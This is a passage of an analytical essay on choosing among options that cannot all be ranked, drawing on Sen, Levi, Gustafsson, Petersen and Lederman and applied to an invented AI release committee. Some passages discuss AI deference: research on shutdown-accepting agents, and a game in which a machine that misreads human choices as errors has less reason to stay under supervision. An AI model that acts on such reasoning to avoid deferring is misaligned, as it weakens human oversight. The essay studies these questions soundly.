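Levi agrees with Sen that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argues that a rational act only has to be "admissible", not optimal. But his standard for admissibility is stricter than Sen's. An option must come first under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options, or under a weighted average of such ways. This extends to values the test that ruled out the split safeguards budget, which applied to probabilities.

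In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) gives the example of two leaders, Tony and George, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. Tony wants to leave at once and George wants to stay. Each gives his favourite option a score of 1 and the other's favourite 0. Suppose both give a phased withdrawal 0.4. Neither of the other options scores higher with both men, so the phased withdrawal is maximal. But however we weight the two men's scores when averaging them, either leaving or staying gets at least 0.5, so the phased withdrawal never comes first. Levi calls it "second worst" and prohibits it. If both men gave it 0.6, it would come first when their scores were weighted equally, and he would permit it.

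A compromise release plan could fail in the same way. Suppose it has the same benefit as A and B and scores 3.5 for biological misuse, 5 for cyber misuse and 3 for loss of control. Sen's rule allows the compromise because neither A nor B dominates it. Levi's rule excludes it because, under any positive weighting, at least one of A and B has a lower total. This follows from the average of A's and B's scores, which is 3, 4.5 and 3, lower than the compromise's scores on the first two hazards and equal on the third.

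Levi thinks that permitting such options abandons standards a rational person should keep. A committee might still defend the compromise because it spreads the risk more evenly between the people exposed to the different hazards. That is a sensible concern, but the three harm scores don't measure evenness. If evenness matters, the committee should make it a criterion, and the compromise might then come first under some weighting.

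Levi's test doesn't settle the original choice. A ranks first on one side of the biological-to-cyber ratio of 1.5 and B ranks first on the other, so both are admissible if the committee's range extends to both sides. Judged by the conflicting values alone, either choice is permissible. Levi holds that such a conflict calls for further principles of choice, which a later section covers.

Perhaps A could be partly justified even if not every weighting favours it. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores graded alternatives to maximality for people with many admissible probability distributions. The simplest version for weightings would measure how much of the range favours each plan. If the ratio of biological to cyber weight runs from 1 to 3, A is safer on three quarters of the range. But the committee could just as well express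 the same weightings as the ratio of cyber to biological weight, which runs from 1/3 to 1, and A is then safer on only half of the range. A graded justification of this kind needs a reason for measuring the range one way rather than the other.

### Parity and commitment

Ruth Chang describes hard choices as ones in which reasons "run out". *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), by the philosopher Akshath Jitendranath, takes that phrase as a starting point. Chang thinks the options in such choices are often on a par. A person can then simply pick one, but Chang argues that the person can also commit to one, and that the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. For example, someone torn between law and music who commits to music gains a new reason to practise the clarinet.

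A developer could do something similar by publicly adopting a policy of putting biological safety first. It would then have a reason to choose A over B beyond the fact that B is not better, and outsiders could check whether its next release follows the same policy.

However, the clarinettist is committing her own life, while most of the risk from a release falls on people other than the developer. The hospital took no part in the developer's commitment. It can accept that the developer acted consistently and still ask why this commitment, and not the opposite one, should determine the risks it faces.

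### Strong maximality

Sen's rule can give odd results when a ranking isn't fully transitive. Bradley imagines a teacher who knows only a range for each student's scores.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and level with him in English. Carol is better than Bob at maths and worse in English, and the teacher ranks them as equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require Ann to rank above Carol, but Bradley thinks the teacher isn't irrational to leave them unranked.

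Nobody ranks above Ann or Carol, so both are maximal. Bradley objects that Carol is supposed to be exactly as good as Bob, and Bob is ruled out because Ann beats him. If two options are equally good, either both should be permissible choices or neither should. Bradley therefore proposes "strong maximality", which first removes every option that another option beats, then removes every option equal to a removed one, and repeats until nothing changes. Here that removes Bob and then Carol, leaving only Ann.

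Bradley proves that, for finite lists, this procedure always leaves at least one option if and only if the ranking is Suzumura consistent. This means the ranking contains no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. The condition is weaker than transitivity, and Sen observes in *The importance of incompleteness* (2018) that it leads towards maximality rather than full optimality.

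When a ranking is transitive, strong maximality gives the same shortlist as Sen's rule, so it keeps both A and B under dominance. But mistakes about ties matter more under strong maximality. Suppose the committee can't rank B against plan D and carelessly records them as equally safe. A beats D, so the rule removes D, and it also removes B because B is recorded as tied with D. Only A is left, although nobody has found a reason to rank it above B. Bradley's example has a similar weakness. The teacher could have left Bob and Carol unranked, since each is better in one subject, and Carol would then have stayed on the shortlist. Safety evaluators who treat overlapping error bars as ties could easily exclude options in the same way.

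### Boot's objection

Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, argues that people can make little progress in comparing societies without a way of integrating their principles. He is responding to Sen's claim that we can compare two imperfect societies without knowing what a perfectly just one would be like, just as we can compare two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. In his view, we still need to know what we are comparing. Mont Blanc is higher than the Matterhorn, but the Matterhorn may be harder to climb. If both height and difficulty matter, we can't say which mountain ranks higher overall until we know how to combine the two. We could then use the same combined standard to identify the top mountain and compare the lesser ones.

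Without such a standard, Boot argues, conflicting principles give contrary directives or none. For example, minimising biological harm favours plan A, while minimising cyber harm favours plan B. More discussion may not help, because equally rational people weigh principles differently. Voting doesn't help either, since majorities can rank three principles in a circle, and a vote wouldn't show why the winning order is right. Boot also warns against improving one aspect of justice in isolation, because doing so could make a society less just overall.

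Boot's model of a better approach is John Rawls's theory, which ranks its principles. Equal basic liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. A committee could rank its hazards in the same way, and it would then know whether to choose A or B.

Boot accepts that people don't need an integrated theory when one option is better on every criterion, or when the same option ranks highest under everyone's weighting of the criteria. But he considers these the easy cases, because there is no disagreement to resolve. He thinks difficult cases are common in a society with many moral outlooks.

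Part of this objection doesn't apply to maximality. Sen's rule permits either option in the unranked pair and requires neither, so it avoids the contradiction of requiring both. A ranking that includes only the comparisons on which everyone agrees also avoids the circles that majority voting can produce, provided each person's own ranking is transitive. The charge of indeterminacy does apply, and Sen accepts it. He says that reasoning alone can't determine which maximal option to choose, and concedes that his approach to justice leaves more pairs unranked than Rawls's does.

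Sen doesn't mention Boot in his lecture, but his demand for a reason why every pair must be ranked also answers Boot. Saying that a complete ranking would make decisions easier isn't enough, because the dispute is about whether a reasoned decision needs one. Sen also thinks that many urgent problems, such as famines and preventable epidemics, need only partial agreement. On this view, the cases Boot considers unproblematic may be the ones that matter most. For a release committee, that depends on the options. An agreed partial ordering is very useful if someone is proposing plan C, but it doesn't help if the committee only has to choose between A and B.

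Boot admits that some competing demands may be impossible to integrate because neither is definitely stronger, and that a theory like Rawls's would then also fail to compare the options. An integrated standard is worth having if people can give reasons for it. Without those reasons, the choice of weights is as unsupported as a direct choice between the plans would have been.

### Are hard choices beyond justification?

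Jitendranath rejects Sen's rule for a different reason. He defines a hard choice as a situation in which no choice is rationally justified, and his main example is Sophie's Choice. A Nazi guard tells Sophie that only one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. Intuitively, the two options are unranked, so both are maximal. Sen's rule therefore implies that Sophie can make a justified choice, which Jitendranath finds implausible.

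Jitendranath also offers a formal argument against Sen's rule. Two options can't each be better than the other, so every pair has a maximal option, and under Sen's rule no choice between two options is hard. He then adds the principle that if you can justify choosing an option from a list, and can also justify a choice between that option and a new one, then adding the new one to the list can't create a hard choice. Any longer list can be built from a pair by adding one option at a time, so the rule and the principle together imply that no choice is hard, however long the list. Anyone who accepts the principle and thinks hard choices exist therefore has to reject Sen's rule.

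The added principle is unnecessary for a partial ordering, because every finite list of options already has a maximal one, so Sen's rule excludes hard choices directly. The dispute is about whether hard choices exist in Jitendranath's sense. In William Styron's novel, the source of the example, both children will be killed if Sophie refuses to choose. A defender of Sen can say that saving either child is justified in the sense that nobody could fault her for it, since the alternative was to lose both. She still has no justification for saving one child rather than the other, which is a large part of what makes the choice so terrible. Jitendranath is right that maximality can't justify her choice in this second sense, but it may still justify it in the first.

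Jitendranath also challenges the story of Buridan's ass. He argues that if the donkey knows it will starve if it hesitates, it has a reason to treat the haystacks as equally good, so the choice is no longer between unranked options. This doesn't seem to follow, because the threat of starvation gives the donkey a reason to prefer either stack to starving, but no reason to rank the stacks against each other. If someone added a handful of hay to one stack, a donkey that couldn't rank them before might still be unable to.

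Where more information could close a gap, Jitendranath says people should keep inquiring rather than treat the options as equal. He gives the example of a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who can't tell whether a drug cocktail with possibly fatal side effects is better than no drug. This is good advice for research, but the doctor has a patient today, and waiting for more information means withholding the drug, which is one of the two options.

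*Hard choices* (Jitendranath, 2024), a policy brief, draws a practical lesson that Sen's supporters could accept, that institutions should arrange things so that fewer hard choices arise. For example, Harvard's philosophy seminar used to start at 5 p.m., when childcare centres closed, so parents had to neglect either their colleagues or their children. Robert Nozick once stood up during a talk and announced that he had to collect his son from hockey practice. The department later changed how it arranged its seminars.

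The release committee could look for a similar way out. If the developer paid for both A's biological safeguards and B's cyber safeguards, it might get a plan E with scores of 2, 3 and 3. If the benefit stayed at 5, E would dominate both A and B, and the committee would no longer have to choose between them. A developer that could have built E has little excuse for presenting the choice between A and B as a tragic dilemma.

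### What a developer can tell the public

Suppose plan E is not feasible and the committee releases A. The dominance ranking supports only some of the statements the committee might make to a regulator.

| Statement | Does the ranking support it? |
|---|---|
| A is safer than C and D | Yes, under every positive weighting |
| No plan on the list ranks above A | Yes |
| A is the safest plan | No, because A and B are unranked |
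| A and B are equally safe | No, for the same reason |
| Releasing A is better than releasing nothing | Only with a further judgement about how much harm the benefit is worth |

To report its choice honestly, the committee would therefore name B as an option that remained open, and say that choosing it would have meant two more points of biological harm and three fewer of cyber harm. Sen wants public discussion to help guide choices between maximal options, and people can't discuss an alternative they don't know about. The committee should also list every plan it considered, since A is maximal only relative to that list and a regulator may think of a plan E. If the committee left A and B unranked because tests were unfinished, it should say which results would change its mind. If it had all the evidence it could get and its members still couldn't rank the two harms, it should say so.

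## Can a series of acceptable choices lead to a worse result?

Suppose the committee has released plan A, and someone proposes switching to plan B. Dominance doesn't rank B below A, so the committee may agree. A month later someone proposes switching from B to D. D has half of B's biological harm, so dominance doesn't rank it below B either, and the committee may agree again. If it agrees both times, it has moved from A, with scores of 2, 6 and 3, to D, with scores of 2, 7 and 3. Neither switch was to a plan that dominance ranks below the one it replaced, but together they added a point of cyber harm and gained nothing.

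This can happen because "not worse than" isn't transitive when some pairs are unranked. Plan B is not worse than A, and D is not worse than B, but D is worse than A. In a complete and transitive ranking, "not worse than" means "at least as good as", which is transitive, so a series of such choices can't lead to a worse plan.

Philosophers call a series like this a money pump, because in the classic examples someone pays at every step. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each switch. After three switches the candidate has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Because the candidate's preferences run in a circle, there is always another switch worth paying for. The committee's ranking has no circle. It permits both switches but requires neither, and much of the debate is about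 that difference.

### How risk can drift across releases

A developer could repeat this pattern over several years. Suppose it requires that no new system be worse than the last one. In the seven hypothetical releases below, loss of control stays at 3 and benefit stays at 5.

| Release | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Safer than the last release on | Earlier releases that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
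| 1 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Cyber | None |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | Biological | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | Cyber | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | Biological | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Cyber | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | Biological | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Every release passes the test, and the developer can truthfully announce an improvement each time, but release 7 is three points worse than release 1 on both hazards.

The developer could prevent this by comparing each new system with all earlier releases. That would have stopped release 3, which release 1 dominates. Comparing each new system only with release 1 isn't enough. Release 4 would pass that check because its cyber score is lower than release 1's, even though release 2 is safer than release 4 on both hazards.

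The developer needs old and new scores on the same scale, so if it changes its tests, it must also run the new tests on the old systems. It can drop any system that another on the list dominates, because the dominating system blocks everything the dropped one would have blocked.

A system with scores of 1.9, 10 and 10 would still pass a check against this record, because no earlier release has a biological score that low. If benefit also counts as a criterion and each new system is more useful than the last, no earlier system can dominate a new one. The developer then has to compare the harms separately, or say how much extra harm the extra benefit is worth.

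### The argument that rationality requires completeness

Gustafsson argues that a rational person has no unranked pairs of options. The argument uses "sourings", where a souring of an option is the same option made certainly worse in one respect. For example, D is a souring of A.

The argument begins with the switch from A to B and then to D. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to end up with D after knowingly giving up A, so at least one of the two switches must be irrational. It can't be the switch from B to D, because by then A is gone and D isn't worse than B. So the mistake was to give up A. Gustafsson adds that this was a mistake even if the committee never goes on to choose D, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what actually happens later. Under the resulting precaution rule, it is irrational to give up an option for a later choice that could leave you with a souring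 of it, unless that choice also offers something better.

A committee that follows the precaution rule keeps A and avoids the two-step series, but Gustafsson gives a longer series that leads it to a worse result. In the release example, the longer series needs two more plans, D′ (with scores of 2, 8 and 3) and B′ (4, 4 and 3). The committee starts with A and knows all four offers in advance.

| Step | If the committee accepts | If it refuses |
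|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets D (2, 7, 3) | It goes to step 2 |
| 2 | It gets D′ (2, 8, 3) | It goes to step 3 |
| 3 | It gets B (4, 3, 3) | It goes to step 4 |
| 4 | It gets B′ (4, 4, 3) | It keeps A (2, 6, 3) |

The committee reasons backwards from step 4, where A and B′ are unranked, so it might choose either. Refusing B at step 3 could leave it with B′, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so under the precaution rule it would take B. The choice at step 2 is then effectively between D′ and B, which are unranked, so it might take D′. Refusing D at step 1 could leave it with D′, which is worse than D, and couldn't lead to anything better than D. The committee therefore takes D, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

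This time the committee's own principles require the loss. The argument has ten premises:

| Premise | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | If two options are unranked, at least one of them has a souring that is still unranked against the other |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If one option in an unranked pair has such a souring, so does the other |
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free |
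| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to give up an option and then choose a souring of it, as in the two-step series |
| Rational decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person in fact chooses later |
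| Decision-tree separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point |
| Backward induction | A rational person predicts their later choices and takes them into account |
| Possibility | Someone could face the four-step series |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation |

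Dominance satisfies the two premises about sourings, since D and D′ are unranked against B, and B′ is unranked against A. Preferential invulnerability is more contentious. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck, so it makes no difference how unlikely the four-step series is. That is a reasonable view of rationality, but a developer who will never face such a series could accept the whole argument and lose nothing in practice by leaving pairs unranked.

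The precaution rule also forbids the committee from switching from A to B even if it is certain that it will then stay with B. Gustafsson acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, but replies that none of the premises behind the rule refers to what the person expects to do. That could equally be a reason to doubt one of the premises. The obvious candidate is decision-tree separability, because it prevents the committee from giving any weight to having already turned down A.

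### Staying with the status quo

The simplest defence is to leave the status quo only for an option that ranks above it. Bewley paired a rule of this kind with his proposal to compare options under every reasonable probability distribution. A committee with plan A would then refuse B and never reach D.

But the rule can also block improvements. Suppose the committee starts with D and can reach A only by switching to B first. B isn't better than D, so the committee stays with D, even though A is better. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it already has, but later decided that this was a mistake. The example with D supports their worry about agents that consider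 one offer at a time, but not about agents that look two steps ahead.

The rule also makes the outcome depend heavily on the starting point. Dominance doesn't rank plan A against no release, so a committee that starts with no release will never move to A, and one that starts with A will never withdraw it. Two committees with the same evidence and values could therefore disagree indefinitely about whether to release.

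### Planning ahead and remembering

A committee that plans ahead can list every outcome the series could lead to. In the two-step series these are A, B and D. A dominates D, so the committee should plan to end with A or B. But if it switches to B and then plans again, only B and D are left, and dominance no longer excludes D.

So the committee has to stick to its plan. Gustafsson considers six versions of this reply, known as resolute choice, and rejects them all. If sticking to a plan means acting against your preferences at the time, it is irrational. If it means changing your preferences, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones. The mildest version, the "Conservative Approach", says to follow your plan unless you prefer to deviate from it. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, the argument for completeness would fail, but sees nothing irrational in switching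 to an option that isn't worse than the planned one.

That may be true, but sticking to the plan only has to be permissible, not required. It is permissible because B isn't worse than D. If the committee may choose either of two unranked plans, it may also let an earlier decision settle which one it chooses.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a policy that does this without a detailed plan: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might be false. One such assumption is that people don't follow policies like this one. A committee that follows it can switch from A to B but not from B to D. In the four-step series, it won't take D′ after refusing D, or B′ after refusing B. Refusing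 the first offer is therefore safe. (The policy doesn't stop the committee from taking D at step 1, when it hasn't turned anything down yet. To avoid that, it also has to look ahead and see that it can still keep A.)

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) proves that combining looking ahead with remembering works. The proofs are part of research on AI agents that don't resist being shut down, which Thornley has proposed building by giving them preferences that leave some options unranked. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans still open to it and keeps those that pass Bradley's strong maximality test. It then excludes any plan that was worse than one available earlier.

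An agent that follows this rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed from the start. Petersen proves this for agents that replan at every step and for agents that predict their own later choices. When events are uncertain, the proof for agents that replan assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Agents that predict their choices don't need this assumption, but for them strong maximality without the memory clause isn't enough to guarantee this result.

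Petersen also proves that when outcomes are certain, no series of offers can force a loss on an agent that uses strong maximality, even if the agent never looks ahead. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson's result, in which a four-step series forces a loss only on people who follow the precaution rule.

An agent that remembers every option it turned down might gradually fill the gaps in its ranking until it behaves as if the ranking were complete. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it will face, because several plans were permissible at the start and following one of them doesn't make the others impermissible. For agents that meet choices they hadn't imagined, Petersen proves that no gaps close if no new options appear, and that if new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how many gaps close. A commenter on the post objects that the rule simply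 completes the ranking at the first step.

The comment is reasonable if we look only at the committee's behaviour. Choosing B over A and then refusing D fits a fixed biological-to-cyber ratio of 1.5 or less. But the committee could just as well have chosen A, and it remains free to choose between B and a new plan with scores of 3, 4 and 3, which is unranked against both A and B.

The committee has to track the combined effect of its decisions as well as the effect of each one. In the earlier example about implied weights, it released A instead of B and later turned down a safeguard for another model. Neither choice was worse than its alternative, but together they led to more harm from both hazards than the opposite choices would have. If harms add up across models, a committee that keeps a running total for each hazard would notice this and accept the safeguard.

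The main drawback of remembering past choices is that they affect what the committee may choose now. Suppose two committees rank all the options the same way and both face a choice between B and D. The one that gave up A has to refuse D, while the other may take it. Gustafsson would say that the first committee is honouring a sunk cost, since it can't get A back. But people who honour sunk costs usually give up something better, and this committee doesn't, because D isn't better than B.

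### A coin toss with a small extra

Chance creates a different problem for unranked options. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, discusses someone who has no preference between two items and still has none when either improves slightly. Suppose A+ is plan A with a cyber score of 5.9 instead of 6, and B+ is plan B with a cyber score of 2.9 instead of 3. The committee must choose between two ways of letting a coin decide.

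| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain toss | A | B |
| Sweetened toss | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened toss seems better because it gives the same chances of slightly better plans. Stochastic dominance, applied to plans instead of losses, ranks it higher. But however the coin lands, the committee won't get a better plan than the plain toss would have given it. On heads it gets B+ instead of A, on tails it gets A+ instead of B, and both pairs are unranked. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, the committee therefore need not prefer the sweetened toss.

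Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, favor the sweetened toss. Opponents can argue that the committee would have no preference if it knew how the coin would land, so it doesn't need one now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that people can't always adopt the attitude they would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. One will turn out better once the coin lands, but a sensible person is indifferent between them before the toss.

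They also suggest looking at the separate considerations behind an overall ranking. Both tosses give an even chance of a biological score of 2 or 4. The average cyber score is 4.5 for the plain toss and 4.4 for the sweetened one. The sweetened toss therefore has the lower expected harm under every positive weighting, and a committee that ranks options by admissible weightings will choose it. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) similarly refines Hare's rule for such cases by using all coherent ways of completing a partial ranking.

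Francis and Gustafsson's last argument starts from the claim that it shouldn't matter which side of a coin gives an apple and which gives poison, and likewise for an orange and poison. They show that this indifference carries over to apples and oranges if preferences are transitive and people ignore the cases in which two gambles have the same result. The plain toss is then exactly as good as one that gives B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened toss has a better result than that one whichever way the coin lands, so it is also better than the plain toss.

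### Negative Dominance

Harvey Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, that is harder to reject. Under this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The sweetened toss passes this test because A+ is better than A.

Ranking by admissible weightings can still violate Negative Dominance. If every positive weighting is admissible, the earlier compromise plan is unranked against both A and B. But its scores are worse than the average of theirs, so a coin toss between A and B has lower expected harm under every weighting. The toss therefore ranks above the compromise, although neither A nor B does.

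Lederman proves more generally that, given some natural constraints on incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance is incompatible with Independence, the earlier axiom about mixing gambles. A person could give up Independence instead, and Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance but weakens Independence. In a related article, *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman asks whether a puzzle about someone who values several different kinds of things shows that rationality requires completeness.

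*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue for completeness. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and a coin flip decides two people's careers.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Artist | Banker | Artist with a small raise | Banker |
| Person 2 | Banker | Artist | Artist | Banker |

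Person 1 does better in lottery 2, with the same even chance of each career plus a possible raise. Person 2 has the same chances in both lotteries. So lottery 2 seems better overall, by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. But lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are unranked, changing one person's career produces an outcome that is unranked against the original, even with a small enough raise. No outcome of lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of lottery 1, so Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 isn't better.

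Tarsney and colleagues show that, given their background assumptions, we must reject at least one of Negative Dominance, Personal Good and the claim that the two lives are unranked. They extend the result from single lives to whole populations, so it also covers people who can rank any two lives but can't always weigh total wellbeing against equality.

They present this as a case for completeness but also explain how to resist it. They think the most natural response for defenders of unranked options is to reject Negative Dominance. That means giving up the idea, popular among those defenders, that people may defer to the lack of preference they would have with full information. They also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict when gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every pair of outcomes is ranked, so at least one of the two principles probably has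 exceptions anyway.

Francis and Gustafsson give a good reason to think Negative Dominance is the one that fails. Suppose a job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package is better on average for both pay and holiday. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, could sensibly prefer the fixed package to the toss without preferring it to either package in the toss, which Negative Dominance forbids.

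### Learning from forced choices

Unranked options can also cause errors in a system that infers people's preferences from their choices. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then use it to adjust the language model. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that this method doesn't let people say they can't rank the two answers. Someone who has to choose anyway may choose differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes a complete ranking will treat this inconsistency as imperfect rationality.

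A standard model treats each choice as a comparison of two utilities with some random noise. The probability of choosing z over y is:

Φ((ν(z) − ν(y)) / (√2 σ))

Here ν is the person's utility, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half. Suppose a committee member chooses A over B half the time and B over D half the time, but always chooses A over D. The first two patterns imply that A, B and D have the same utility, so under the model the member would choose D over A half the time, but the member never does. No utility function fits all three patterns, although the member has made no mistakes.

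Mistaking choices between unranked options for errors can affect whether an AI system stays under human control. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a machine can carry out a new action, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to allow it. If the person is fully rational, the machine always remains under their supervision. If the person sometimes makes errors, the machine remains under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. A machine that mistakes unranked options for errors therefore has less reason to defer to the person.

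Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people keep both options and having the machine learn several utility functions. In one simulation, a person with two hidden utilities chooses an option worth 9.47 on one and 3.05 on the other over an option worth 7.25 and 1.79, but keeps both when the alternative is worth 9.10 and 8.88. After 100 choices among 60 options, the model had recovered both utilities, apart from changes of scale that preserve their order. The method still has to distinguish real conflicts between values from pairs of options that are too similar to tell apart.

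Allowing this answer also helps with people who choose consistently. Someone who always picks A over B out of habit won't look irrational, but a system that learns from their choices will wrongly conclude that they think A is better.

### What survives of the case for completeness

Money pumps are a much stronger argument against circular preferences than against unranked options. Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences needs six premises instead of ten and doesn't depend on the precaution rule. Petersen's results show that an agent can leave pairs of options unranked and still avoid dominated plans if it looks ahead and remembers what it has turned down. The coin tosses are a stronger argument against unranked options than money pumps are, but mainly for people strongly committed to Negative Dominance, and the job example gives them a reason to give it up.

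A complete ranking does have a practical advantage, because it doesn't require records of releases before the last one. Under any fixed positive weighting, the rule "no worse than the last release" would have stopped the drift in the invented series by release 3. If release 2 had passed, it would have been at least as good as release 1 and therefore better than release 3, which would have failed. Developers with good records have less need for a single weighting, but a developer that has lost its old test results, or whose release decisions pass from one team to another, might reasonably adopt one even if it can't fully justify the number.

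## Do separate limits for each hazard avoid weighing risks?

A developer that can't justify a single weighting could set a limit on each hazard and release a system only if it stays within all of them. Nobody then has to add biological harm to cyber harm. Suppose the committee sets all three limits at 5. It also considers a new plan, F, which scores 5 on every hazard and has the same benefit as the other plans.

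| Option | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Total with equal weights | Within every limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 | No |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | No |
| D | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 | No |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| N (no release) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Of the original four plans, only B passes. F also passes, although most people would consider A safer. A scores three points lower than F on biological harm and two points lower on loss of control, but it scores one point higher on cyber harm, which puts it over the limit. If biological misuse and loss of control have equal weight, F is safer than A only if cyber misuse has more than five times that weight.

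Plans that are below every limit all pass, even if one dominates another, as B dominates F. A plan that exceeds any limit fails, however safe it is on the other hazards, so a plan with scores of 0, 5.1 and 0 would fail however large its benefit.

The verdicts never contradict dominance, because if a plan passes, any plan that is at least as safe on every hazard also passes. The limits determine which plans the committee may release, but N passes any set of limits, so the committee must still decide whether to release one.

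### Limits as a ranking by the worst hazard

The rule is closely related to the worst-category rule, a complete ordering that ranks plans by their highest single harm score. B comes first with a worst score of 4, then F with 5, then A and C tied at 6, and D last with 7. The tie is a defect because A dominates C. Breaking ties by the second-worst score fixes it, since A's is 3 and C's is 5. Anyone using either version must assume that a 6 for cyber misuse is as serious as a 6 for biological misuse.

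When every limit is 5, a plan passes exactly when its worst score is at most 5, so the limits just draw a line across this ranking. If the limits differ, we can divide each score by its limit and look at the largest result:

M(X) = max(h₁(X)/L₁, h₂(X)/L₂, h₃(X)/L₃)

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the limits for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, and plan X passes when M(X) is at most 1. With limits of 3, 6 and 5, M(A) is exactly 1, so A passes, while B's biological score raises M(B) to 1.33, so B fails. One point of biological harm uses up as much of its limit as two points of cyber harm, so the limits set how the hazards compare even though they aren't weights in a sum.

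So committee members who disagree about A and B are likely to disagree about the limits too. Those who favour B will want limits of 5, 5 and 5, and those who favour A will want 3, 6 and 5. They could compromise on limits loose enough for both plans, but the lowest such limits are 4, 6 and 3, which would also allow a plan that scores exactly 4, 6 and 3. That plan would combine B's biological risk with A's cyber risk and be worse than either. The same problem arises with any two unranked plans, because separate limits that allow both also allow a plan with the higher of their two scores on every hazard.

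### Strict priority for one hazard

The committee can also get a complete ordering by ranking the hazards by importance. It then compares plans on the most important hazard and looks at the next one only to break a tie. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter, then second, and so on. It respects dominance and needs no common unit, but the result depends heavily on which hazard comes first.

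| Order of the hazards | Order of the plans, safest first |
|---|---|
| Biological, cyber, loss of control | A, D, B, F, C |
| Cyber, biological, loss of control | B, F, A, C, D |
| Loss of control, biological, cyber | A, D, B, C, F |

Strict priority replaces ordinary trade-offs with an extreme one, in which any reduction in the top-priority hazard, however small, outweighs any increase in the others. If biological misuse comes first and a new test puts D's biological score at 1.99 instead of 2, D moves ahead of A, even though D has one more point of cyber harm. No test of biological risk is accurate enough for a difference of 0.01 to justify that change in ranking.

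Treating small differences as ties is the obvious fix, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose biological scores within half a point of each other count as tied, and three plans have biological and cyber scores of (2.0, 6), (2.4, 5) and (2.8, 4). The second plan beats the first on cyber misuse, and the third beats the second in the same way, but the first beats the third on biological misuse. Circular preferences are the most exposed to money pumps. Rounding the scores into fixed bands avoids the circle, but two almost identical plans can still fall into different bands.

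Both complete orderings also put N first, because it scores 0 on every hazard. If benefit only breaks ties between plans with identical harms, neither ordering can favour releasing a system that does any harm. Limits avoid this problem because harm within them doesn't count against a plan, so the choice between plans that pass can depend on benefit. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to judge how much harm is acceptable for the sort of benefit that AI systems bring. But whether a particular plan passes doesn't depend on its own benefit, so F would still pass if its benefit were 0.1.

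### Why small risks add up

A system can be within every limit and still be dangerous overall. Suppose a system poses ten independent hazards, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and 1% is the limit for each. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

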